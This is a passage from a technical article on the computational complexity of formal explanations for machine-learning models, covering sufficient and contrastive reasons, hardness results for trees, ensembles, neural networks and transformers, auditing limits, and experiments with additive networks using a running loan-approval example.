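there exists S with |S| ≤ k such that, for all x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may be hard. The question "Could changing at most two attributes get this applicant refused?" is in NP. The proof is the changed application, and running the model on it once confirms that it is refused.

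For problems in the class coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. The question "Is {income} a sufficient reason?" is in coNP because one applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor is enough to prove that it isn't. No single applicant could prove that {guarantor} is sufficient, because that is a claim about everyone who has a guarantor.

The lender's question contains both difficulties. Someone can propose {guarantor} as the set S, but checking the proposal is itself a coNP question. Questions of the form "there exists … such that for all …" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved either.

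The smallest contrastive reason is easier to compute. It requires a set of attributes and new values for them, so both quantifiers are "there exists". A single proof can supply both the set and the values, so the question is in NP. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason avoids the outer quantifier, because each check in the deletion procedure contains only a "for all".

### Trees, ensembles and networks

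*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard these questions are for several types of model. It proposes calling one type more interpretable than another if the questions are easier to answer for it. The table combines these results with later ones from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* on tree ensembles. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

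| Model | Subset-minimal reason | Smallest reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Ensemble with a fixed number of trees | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Ensemble with any number of trees | one coNP-complete check per attribute | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
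| Neural network | one coNP-complete check per attribute | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

The entries for single trees and networks still held in February 2026, when *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviewed the known results.

In a decision tree, a program can list, for each leaf with the opposite decision, the attributes on which the path to that leaf conflicts with the applicant. Suppose a tree for the loan model tests the guarantor first, then income, then debt. For the applicant with all three advantages, the two "refuse" leaves give the lists {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. A shortest list is a smallest contrastive reason. By the hitting-set relation, a sufficient reason must share an attribute with every list. Checking whether a given set does so is quick, but finding the smallest such set is hard when there are many lists.

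For a linear model, the program can rank the attributes by how much each one supports the decision, then add them to the explanation in that order until they guarantee the decision. This works because each attribute contributes a fixed number of points, whatever the values of the others.

A tree ensemble is much harder to explain because its prediction combines the votes of many trees. A program has to work out which combinations of leaves, one from each tree, a single applicant could reach, and k trees with m leaves each have mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768, which is manageable, but a hundred such trees have 2⁵⁰⁰. The problem remains intractable even when every tree has a small constant size. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations are needed.

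Linear models lose their computational advantage when even two are combined. Suppose each attribute is worth a number of points. One model approves applicants with at least 1,000 points, the other approves those with at most 1,000, and the lender requires approval from both. An applicant then gets a loan only by scoring exactly 1,000. Determining whether any set of attributes adds up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

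Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute. They depend on counting the completions that have a given decision, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Even with independent attributes, exact computation is intractable for tree ensembles and neural networks. It is also intractable for the yes-or-no decision of a single linear model, unless the weights are small whole numbers.

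### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

A reduction proves that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve another problem that is known to be hard. For networks, the starting point is satisfiability, the question of whether any choice of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly translate any such formula into a network of ordinary neurons. Each neuron computes relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 and 1,

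NOT x = relu(1 − x),

x AND y = relu(x + y − 1).

An OR can be built from these two, since "x or y" means "not (neither x nor y)". The loan model, for instance, needs only three neurons:

h₁ = relu(income + debt − 1),

h₂ = relu(1 − h₁ − guarantor),

output = relu(1 − h₂).

The neuron h₁ is 1 if the applicant has adequate income and low debt, and h₂ is 1 if the applicant meets neither condition for approval.

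Any formula can be converted into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. To decide whether the formula is satisfiable, we first run the network on an arbitrary input. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable. If the output is 0, we check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the network outputs 0 for every input, meaning the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore decide satisfiability quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

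Finding a sufficient reason remains hard even if it can be much longer than the smallest one. Suppose a network approves applicants who have a guarantor and whose other attributes make none of 100 copies of the formula true, where each copy uses its own attributes. For an approved applicant, {guarantor} is a sufficient reason if the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, some change to the attributes of any one copy would lead to refusal, so a sufficient reason must fix the guarantor and at least one attribute in each copy, which makes at least 101 attributes. An algorithm that always found a reason at most 100 times as long as the smallest would therefore return at most 100 attributes if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 101 if it is satisfiable, so the length of its answer would be enough to decide satisfiability. The same argument works for any other factor with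 enough copies.

Bassan and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest explanations of single decisions cannot be approximated within any bound, even under very simple assumptions. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, find similar barriers to approximation and warn that they could affect whether laws requiring explanations are feasible. If a regulator required explanations within, say, twice the minimum length, no fast algorithm could produce them for every network, unless P = NP.

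A separate reduction, from the graph problem vertex cover, shows that finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard. Vertex cover is like placing cameras at as few junctions as possible on a road map so that every road has a camera on at least one end. Each attribute records whether a junction has a camera (1) or not (0), and the network approves a plan if it covers every road. One neuron per road is enough to check this, since relu(1 − x − y), where x and y are the attributes for the road's two ends, is 1 only when neither end has a camera. The network rejects a map with no cameras, and the smallest change that leads to approval is to add cameras at the smallest set of junctions that covers every road. Finding that change therefore solves vertex cover, which is NP-hard.

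A network like this has a single hidden layer, and in general the hardness results for networks apply to those with only a few layers. Explanations may still be harder to compute for deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest contrastive reason is harder to find for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, under a further assumption about complexity classes and with limits on the number of digits in the weights.

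### Restricting attention to realistic inputs

Restricting a guarantee to realistic applicants leaves fewer inputs to check, but it can make the guarantee harder to compute, because the program also needs a way to tell which applicants are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) uses a second model for this, a detector that accepts realistic inputs and rejects all others. Its definition of a sufficient reason is the earlier one with constraints, except that the constraints may now be as complicated as a neural network, and they often have to be. In the paper's example, a small decision tree can tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, but recognising whether an image shows a digit at all takes a much more expressive model. Finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time for the tree alone, but becomes NP-hard when an expressive detector is added.

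In the loan example, suppose a tree approves everyone with a guarantor and refuses everyone else. To find out whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for an approval, a program must determine whether any realistic applicant lacks a guarantor. If the detector is a network, the program must search for an input that has no guarantor and that the network accepts as realistic. This is the satisfiability problem again, and the tree's simplicity doesn't make it easier. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of explanation types, the difficulty of the computation depends mainly on the detector.

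They also ask whether one model could both classify inputs and mark the unrealistic ones. This works for neural networks and for decision trees, where a program can attach a copy of the classifier wherever the detector's tree accepts an input. It does not work for linear classifiers, assuming P ≠ NP, which fits the finding that two linear models together are already hard to explain.

Restricting the inputs takes more computation and makes the guarantee depend on the accuracy of another model, the detector. If the detector wrongly marks some real applicants as unrealistic, the lender may refuse one of them despite a "sufficient" reason for approval.

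### Models known only through queries

All these results assume that the program can read the model. But an applicant or auditor can often only submit applications and see the decisions. The main limit is then the number of applications they have to submit, rather than computing time.

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how many queries it takes to find a sufficient reason for a model's decision. It considers models with n yes-or-no attributes in which every decision has some sufficient reason of at most k attributes. For an arbitrary model, finding a reason of that length takes at least on the order of 2ᵏ + k log n queries. To see where 2ᵏ comes from, suppose a lender approves only people with one secret combination of values for 20 of its 1,000 attributes. A single wrong value among those 20 is a sufficient reason for refusal. But only about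 one in a million random applications is approved, and until the first approval an auditor learns almost nothing about which attributes matter.

Guaranteed explanations are much easier to compute for monotone models, in which a better value never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan model is monotone, so an auditor can test whether {guarantor} guarantees approval by submitting the application of someone who has a guarantor and nothing else in their favor. That is the worst possible completion, so if the model approves it, it approves all the others. Each "for all" check therefore takes one query, and the deletion procedure finds a subset-minimal reason with at most n queries.

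Blanc and colleagues reduce the dependence on n with an algorithm that starts with no attributes instead of all of them. It repeatedly fixes the attribute with the most influence on the decision until the decision can no longer change. It repeats this process to build a moderately small reason for the actual input, then trims that reason by deletion. The number of queries grows in proportion to k⁸ log n, while the proven minimum is k log n. If we ignore constant factors, this beats plain deletion for k = 2 once there are about 3,000 attributes, but for k = 5 only beyond about nine million, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for now. The auditor must also be free to choose the queries, because with random examples alone, the number needed grows exponentially with k even for a monotone model.

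### Checking someone else's explanations

The lender might supply the explanations itself, so that the auditor only has to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor or group of users that pools the decisions and explanations given to a random sample of people. The paper treats an explanation as a region around the person's input and a simple rule that should match the model within that region. A sufficient reason has this form because its region contains everyone who shares the listed values, and its rule is that they all get the same decision.

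To test an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who match it. If all eight combinations of attributes are equally common, half of all applicants match {guarantor} and a quarter match {income, debt}. But if an explanation lists 20 independent attributes, each with a value that half of all applicants share, only about one applicant in a million matches it. The auditor could collect hundreds of thousands of cases without finding one that tests the explanation.

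Let λ be the share of people who fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs in order to estimate how often the explanations are bad grows roughly as 1/λ. The proof holds for regions defined by ranges of values with a constant decision inside, provided that at least one attribute varies continuously. It covers every possible auditing method, including those that combine weak evidence from many regions. They also give a method that succeeds with roughly

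1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ is the error rate above which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is the tolerance in applying that threshold, and ε₂ is the tolerance in the final estimate. Small regions are therefore the main obstacle.

With many attributes, the region an explanation covers can be extremely small, even for simple models. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. Any explanation that uses a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 attributes.

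The framework does not cover SHAP scores, which define no region. An explanation that passes the audit may still be untrustworthy in other ways, since a lender can choose among several correct reasons and show only the most flattering one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users can't audit explanations on their own in complex settings, and that a third party needs more access to the model.

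The problem is easier if the auditor chooses the queries and the lender answers truthfully. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how to find out whether a model ever uses a particular attribute. Suppose a lender approves people whose income and savings add up to at least 100 thousand euros, and refuses a 30-year-old with 40 thousand of each. The auditor asks for the nearest applicant who would be approved, and the lender returns a 30-year-old with 50 thousand of each. In a linear model, the difference between the two applicants is proportional to the weights, so this one answer shows that income and savings count equally and age does not count.

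Other kinds of explanation help less. In the worst case, anchors, which give a region where the decision stays the same, can add nothing to the decisions alone. If explanations show the path taken through a decision tree, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of nodes. In experiments, though, typical anchors saved many queries, and auditing a tree took considerably fewer queries than the tree had nodes. A single query is enough for linear models only if the explanation is honest and the auditor knows the type of model, and audits are most necessary when the auditor can't assume honesty.

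### Transformers and inputs of unlimited length

The loan model has eight possible inputs, so a program can always compute a guaranteed explanation by trying them all. A language model takes text as input. If that text can have any length, "for all completions" covers infinitely many cases, and there may be no algorithm for computing such an explanation.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one input. Checking a sufficient reason requires answering questions of this kind. In one of their examples, certain words explain why a spam filter rejects a message if the filter rejects every message that contains them. To check the explanation, a program has to determine whether the filter accepts at least one message that contains those words.

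They prove that the problem is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders, so no program can give the correct answer for every encoder in the class, however long it runs. Encoders in this class have the following features:

- They use hardmax attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. Real transformers normally use softmax, which gives every position some weight.
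- Their representation of each position includes its number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.
- They compute attention scores with a scalar product followed by a small neural network.
- Their numbers can be as large and precise as the input requires.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which types may lie next to or below each other. The puzzle is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on, starting and ending with given types. No algorithm solves every such puzzle. A tiling written out row by row is a sequence of symbols, and for any puzzle there is a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the correct tilings. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. A program that could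 tell whether any given encoder accepts at least one input would therefore solve every puzzle, so no such program exists.

The problem is still undecidable when precision is limited to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because that many bits can represent the positions the encoder has to calculate.

The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, where every number has the same limited number of bits for inputs of any length. The encoder can then distinguish only finitely many situations. If its position codes also repeat at regular intervals, as is common in practice, any long enough accepted text contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. A program can guess such a text and check it, so the problem is in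 NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long proofs. Sälzer and colleagues show that if position codes are not required to repeat, the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. This hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if running time is measured against the maximum length, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in that length.

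For the idealised encoders, undecidability means that no automatic method can always finish with a correct answer, though a method that sometimes gives up is still possible. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether undecidability holds with softmax. It does not apply to deployed models, because they have fixed-width numbers and a maximum input length. The practical obstacle for those models is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with input length.

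### How long a complete explanation has to be

With unlimited computing time, a lender could find every explanation considered so far for a model with finitely many inputs, but it might still be unable to write a complete account of the model that anyone could read. Suzuki and Wang proved a limit of this kind in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (May 2026).

Their inequality concerns completely faithful explanations. Such an explanation is a text e from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. For an input x and an output y, let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to y. The perplexity is 1/Q(y | x), which is low when the model predicts y well. Let C(y | x) be the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If e explains the model's behaviour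 on x and each character takes up at most L bits, then

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where |e| is the number of characters, the logarithms are to base 2, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, x or y.

The proof uses data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode y in about −log Q(y | x) bits, since good codes give likely outputs short descriptions. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program. The small logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

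Suppose an answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model predicts it well enough to encode it in 2,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation then needs about 7,974 bits, or at least 1,140 characters of 7 bits each. Averaged over the inputs and outputs seen in use, the inequality implies that a model cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have explanations that are both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing the rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

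The result covers models that involve chance, including language models and image generators, as well as deterministic models, which assign a probability of 1 to a single output. For a language model, the explanation has to account for the probabilities of the possible outputs, not the random draw that produced a particular answer. The inequality can also cover a model's internal calculations if they are counted as part of its output.

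The inequality restricts explanations only when the model predicts outputs much better than any short description could, so a complex output does not always require a long explanation. A typical sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also needs 1,000 bits to encode it, and "every sequence is equally likely" explains that model completely. The inequality also does not restrict explanations of a single yes-or-no decision, since a tiny program can print either answer. It would apply to a long list of decisions treated as one output, but for the loan model even that list has a short explanation, because the formula generates all of it.

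The constant c also depends on the program that interprets the explanations. If that program already contained a copy of the language model, "run the copy" would be a complete explanation. A human reader who knows a lot about the world has a similar advantage, and the inequality does not measure its size.

A sufficient reason is not a completely faithful explanation in this sense. {guarantor} guarantees one decision without describing the rest of the model, so it can be short however complex the model is. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. No program can compute their measure of complexity in general, and the measure also ignores running time. An explanation can therefore meet the length limit and still be useless to an applicant, because turning it into an answer might take centuries.

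### Worst cases and practice

Marques-Silva objects that people too readily assume that problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard in practice. An NP-hard problem has no fast algorithm that works for every input, unless P = NP, but the inputs that arise in practice may be much easier. The simplex algorithm for optimisation can take exponential time in the worst case but hardly ever does. Solvers for logic and arithmetic have also improved greatly over the past two decades. With suitable translations into logic, they compute explanations for decision lists and random forests efficiently, although both are on the list of intractable models. Barceló and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework's focus on worst cases is a limitation.

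This is a good answer to the entries in the table, and to the hardness of restricting explanations to realistic inputs. Those results show that some models are hard to explain, but a particular lender's model may not be one of them. The tiling encoders are also built to be difficult, so a solver may still succeed on an ordinary encoder. However, no solver, however much improved, could work for the whole idealised class.

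The objection is weaker against the limits on queries. These are also worst-case results, and the experiments with anchors show that typical cases can be easier. But a faster solver can't supply missing information about a hidden model or make up for a sample that contains nobody from the relevant region. The length inequality holds for every model, not just in the worst case, and doesn't depend on computing speed.

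Logic-based methods have also worked much less well in practice on neural networks than on trees. Marques-Silva wrote in 2024 that explaining medium-sized and large networks had been a challenge since 2019, and that scalability had been a major limitation of logic-based explanation from the start.

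## How interactions between attributes drive the cost

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because the effect of freeing one attribute depends on which others are already free. For example, the loan applicant with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor is still guaranteed approval if only income is free, because of the guarantor. Approval is also guaranteed if only the guarantor attribute is free, because income is adequate and debt is low. But if both are free, approval is no longer guaranteed, because the model rejects applicants with low debt, inadequate income and no guarantor.

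A program that tested the three attributes separately would find that it can free any one of them. If it then freed all three, it would return the empty set, which guarantees nothing. *FAME* states the general rule that attributes can be irrelevant individually but critical together, so separate checks do not justify freeing several at once. Each check in the deletion procedure therefore has to wait for the result of the previous one.

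Testing attributes separately can still show that some belong in every sufficient reason. These are the attributes that fail the test, meaning that freeing one can change the decision while all the others are fixed. A program can run these tests in parallel and fix every attribute that fails. For an applicant with adequate income, low debt and no guarantor, income and debt both fail, so both belong in every reason. No attribute fails for the applicant with all three advantages, so the tests do not help in that case.

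### Networks that add up one attribute at a time

In some models, the losses from freeing individual attributes can be added up, even though the yes-or-no answers about whether each one can be freed cannot be combined. The loan model makes the same decisions as a points system that gives one point for adequate income, one for low debt and two for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least two points. The applicant has four points, two more than necessary. Freeing income can lower the score by one point, freeing debt by one, and freeing the guarantor by two. Approval is guaranteed as long as the losses from the freed attributes total at most two. A program that starts with the smallest losses frees income and debt and then stops, leaving {guarantor}, which is the smallest sufficient reason.

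Neural additive models are networks with this structure. Each attribute has its own small network fᵢ, and the model approves if the score

F(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

is at least zero. A small network can turn income into points in any way, for example with a curve that rises and then levels off, but no term depends on two attributes. Let Δᵢ be the most that the score can fall when attribute i is free, which is fᵢ(aᵢ) minus the lowest value of fᵢ. For an approved input a, a set S is sufficient exactly when

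Σ over i not in S of Δᵢ ≤ F(a).

This condition still holds if we replace an attribute in S with one outside S that has a larger loss. So if any set of k attributes is sufficient, the k attributes with the largest losses are also sufficient. A program can therefore sort the attributes instead of searching through sets.

The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* needs only the order of the losses Δᵢ, so it doesn't have to minimise a neural network exactly. Each verification query checks whether fᵢ is always at least some value, such as 0.3, and the answer halves the interval that contains the minimum. The program stops halving when the intervals for different attributes no longer overlap. These queries can run in parallel, each on a small network with a single input. The program then uses binary search to find the shortest sufficient part of the sorted list, which takes about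 five queries on the whole model for 30 attributes. Nearly equal losses take longer to separate, but the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of bits needed to write down the model. For ordinary networks, finding a smallest reason can take exponentially many queries.

On breast cancer data, the smallest reasons had 4 attributes on average and took 36 seconds each to compute, while deletion in a fixed order kept 16.6 attributes and took 635 seconds. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the smallest reasons were also shorter than those from fixed-order deletion (5.6 attributes against 15.6) but took about twice as long. On a third dataset, deleting the least sensitive attributes first gave reasons almost as short as the smallest ones (3.82 attributes against 3.76).

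People usually interpret additive networks by plotting each curve from sample points. To test this practice, researchers replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of the explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, and one such dip is enough to invalidate a guarantee.

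### Where additivity does not help

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows which other questions become easier for additive models. The table lists its results for additive networks alongside those for ordinary networks. The #P-complete entries are counting problems, such as finding how many applicants a model approves, and researchers believe they are even harder than problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

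| Question | Ordinary network | Additive network, continuous attributes | Additive network, few values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomially many solver calls | polynomial time |
| Smallest contrastive reason | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Does an attribute ever affect a decision? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
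| SHAP scores for the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| SHAP scores for F(x) itself | #P-complete | #P-complete | polynomial time |

With continuous attributes, only finding the smallest sufficient reason gets easier. Checking a single reason remains hard because one number can store many yes-or-no values in its digits, so even a network with one input can encode a satisfiability problem. If each attribute has only a few values, a program can find the minimum of each small network by running it on every value of its attribute. It can also calculate the minimum directly if the terms are piecewise cubic curves instead of networks.

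The threshold causes the remaining difficulties in the last column. With independent attributes, SHAP scores for F(x) need only the average of each term, but those for the decision depend on how many combinations reach the threshold. Similarly, an attribute affects some decision only if the other attributes can bring the score close enough to the threshold for that attribute to change the outcome. Checking this is a version of the subset sum problem. As with linear models, small whole-number weights make the counting manageable.

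Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest dividing numerical attributes into bands and rounding the weights. A lender that did this would get guarantees quickly, but they would apply to a coarser model that treats everyone in the same income band alike. They leave open how interactions between attributes would change the results.

### Groups of attributes

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, took up that question. They study networks that add up terms for groups of attributes:

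F(x) = b + Σ over groups T of f_T(x_T),

where x_T contains the values of the attributes in T, and the groups can overlap. The order of the model is the size of its largest group, so an ordinary additive network has order 1. The loan model can be written with order 2, as −1/2 plus 1 for adequate income together with low debt, plus 1 for a guarantor.

In this form, the score of the applicant with all three advantages is 3/2. The most it can fall is 1, whether income, debt or both are freed. If the program added the separate losses for income and debt, it would get 2, which is more than 3/2, and wrongly conclude that {guarantor} is not sufficient.

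The points system avoids this problem for the loan model, but not every rule has a points system. Suppose a lender approves anyone with adequate income and low debt, or with a guarantor and savings. No points system matches this rule. If one did, each pair would reach the pass mark, so the four attributes would total at least twice the pass mark. But adequate income and a guarantor aren't enough for approval, and neither are low debt and savings, so the same four attributes would also have to total less than twice the pass mark.

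For an applicant with all four advantages, freeing any one attribute is safe. Freeing income and debt together is also safe, but freeing income and the guarantor is not. Testing the attributes one at a time gives the same result for all four, so no ranking of them could show which pairs are safe.

Refaeli and colleagues state that for some constant group size, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for ordinary networks. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of solver calls would then be enough. However, their published proof has a gap. It starts from the problem of shortening one term of a logical formula, and it requires that term to contain every variable in the formula but at most a constant number d of variables. The formula therefore has at most d variables, which makes the starting problem easy.

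The theorem is still true, because a different construction works. Consider puzzles that ask whether some choice of yes-or-no values for the variables in X ensures that, for all values of the variables in Y, at least one condition on a list holds. Such puzzles are Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when each condition involves at most three variables. We can turn any of them into a model as follows:

- Each variable in X becomes two attributes, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each variable in Y becomes one attribute. All attributes are 1 in the input to be explained.
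- The score starts at −1/2 and rises by 1 for every condition that holds. A condition that needs a variable in X to be "yes" or "no" checks whether the matching attribute is 1.
- The score falls far below zero if both attributes in any pair are 0.

If the model refuses the input, the puzzle has no solution. A sufficient reason for approval must fix at least one attribute in every pair. If its size is limited to the number of pairs, it fixes exactly one in each, which amounts to choosing values for X. The other attribute in each pair is free, and its worst value is 0, because a 1 can only make more conditions hold. The fixed set is therefore sufficient exactly when the choice works for all values of Y. No group in this model has more than three attributes, and a standard substitution with one extra attribute per condition reduces the maximum to two. Interactions between two attributes are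 therefore enough to make the problem as hard as it is for an ordinary network.

### Separate copies of a shared attribute

One way around this result is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to compute. A set of attributes is strongly sufficient if the decision stays the same even when each free attribute can take a different value in each group. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no attributes, the input (1, 0, 1), and two terms, f₁₂(x₁, x₂) and f₂₃(x₂, x₃). They fix x₁ and x₃ and leave x₂ free.

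| Value of x₂ in f₁₂ | Value of x₂ in f₂₃ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Only the first two rows describe real inputs, and both have a positive score, so the first and third attributes are sufficient. They are not strongly sufficient, because the score is −4 when the copies differ. Strongly sufficient sets are always sufficient, since real inputs are the cases where all copies agree, but the smallest strongly sufficient set can be larger than the smallest sufficient reason.

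With separate copies, the worst case for one group no longer depends on the others. A set is strongly sufficient exactly when the groups' largest possible losses add up to at most the score's distance from zero. In the example, f₁₂ is at its lowest value and f₂₃ can lose 5, but the score is 1, so the set is not strongly sufficient.

The algorithm first bounds the loss of each group for every choice of free attributes within it. For a model with a term for each of 22 attributes and each pair of them, that means 715 bounds. An optimisation solver then looks for the fewest attributes to fix, once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds. If both answers have the same size, the one from the upper bounds is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, verification queries halve the uncertain intervals and the solver runs again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the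 length of the model's description, although each call to the solver can be hard.

### Merging groups that overlap

The second way around the hardness result keeps the ordinary definition of sufficiency but requires a sparse model, in which few groups overlap. The program merges all groups that share attributes, directly or through a chain of other groups, and then runs the same algorithm on the merged groups. Each attribute now has only one copy, so strong and ordinary sufficiency are the same, and the result is a smallest sufficient reason.

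Merging the two terms in the example gives a single group of three attributes. The group's value is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so the algorithm correctly accepts the first and third attributes as sufficient. In the loan model, {income, debt} and {guarantor} do not overlap, so they do not need to be merged.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest merged group, because a group of s attributes has 2ˢ possible sets of free attributes. If every attribute interacts with every other, merging puts them all in one group, and the method loses its advantage.

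The sparse method also works for smallest contrastive reasons. Separate copies do not work for these, because the decision may change only when the copies conflict, as in the row with −4. No real input corresponds to conflicting copies, so an applicant could not act on such a change.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on models of order 2 and let free numerical attributes vary by up to 0.1 standard deviations. One set of models had terms for all pairs of attributes, and the other was sparse. They compared each method with deletion in a fixed order and deletion in order of sensitivity. The table gives the average explanation length as a percentage of all attributes, using the better of the two deletion results for each model.

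| Dataset | All pairs: separate copies | All pairs: deletion | Sparse: merged groups | Sparse: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California Housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| German Credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
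| Heart Disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

Separate copies gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets but were fastest on eight, often by a wide margin. On COMPAS, they took 26 seconds on average, compared with 1,806 for the faster form of deletion. Merged groups gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets and were fastest on all except California Housing and Diabetes.

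Some of the largest gains in length come from datasets on which deletion rarely finished. With the all-pairs models, fixed-order deletion ran out of time on 196 of 200 German Credit cases. On Adult, the gain disappears when separate copies are compared with VeriX+, a better form of deletion that tests whole blocks of attributes with a single joint query. VeriX+ produced explanations of 25.5% on the cases it finished, about the same as separate copies, but it was slower, with a median time of 332 seconds against 18.

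Exhaustive search was feasible on two datasets with eight attributes each. The true smallest reasons had on average 0.62 attributes on Diabetes and 1.26 on California Housing, compared with 0.82 and 1.57 for reasons found with separate copies. In one case from Heart Disease, separate copies gave a reason with five attributes, while sensitivity-based deletion gave one with eight. The method rules out only a strongly sufficient set of four attributes, though the paper presents the result as proof that no explanation of that size exists.

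Interactions improved accuracy on three of the four datasets where the researchers compared models of order 1 and 2. On California Housing, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.9% with all pairs and 87.8% with the sparse model. On COMPAS, it rose from 66.5% to 67.4% with all pairs and 68.0% with the sparse model. It did not change on Heart Disease. The gains were modest, and the interactions made explanations much slower. An explanation on Heart Disease took about 1 second for the model of order 1, 131 seconds with all pairs and 183 seconds with the sparse model.

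### Dense interactions and ordinary networks

Explaining even a sparse model quickly becomes too slow as its groups of attributes grow. On Bike Sharing, the researchers trained sparse models of orders 2, 3 and 4, whose merged groups could contain up to four, five and six attributes respectively. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8%, then 93.0%. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds at order 2 to 914 seconds at order 3. At order 4, the method produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 31.8% of cases.

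Larger regions also make explanations longer. When numerical attributes in Heart Disease could take any value in the range of the training data, the average explanation with separate copies grew from 29% of the attributes to 61%.

The results show that interactions make the smallest set hard to find, because without them a program can find it by ranking the attributes. Checking a given set can be hard even without interactions, since it is coNP-complete for additive networks with continuous attributes. In monotone networks, by contrast, checking a set takes only one query, but finding the smallest one is still hard.

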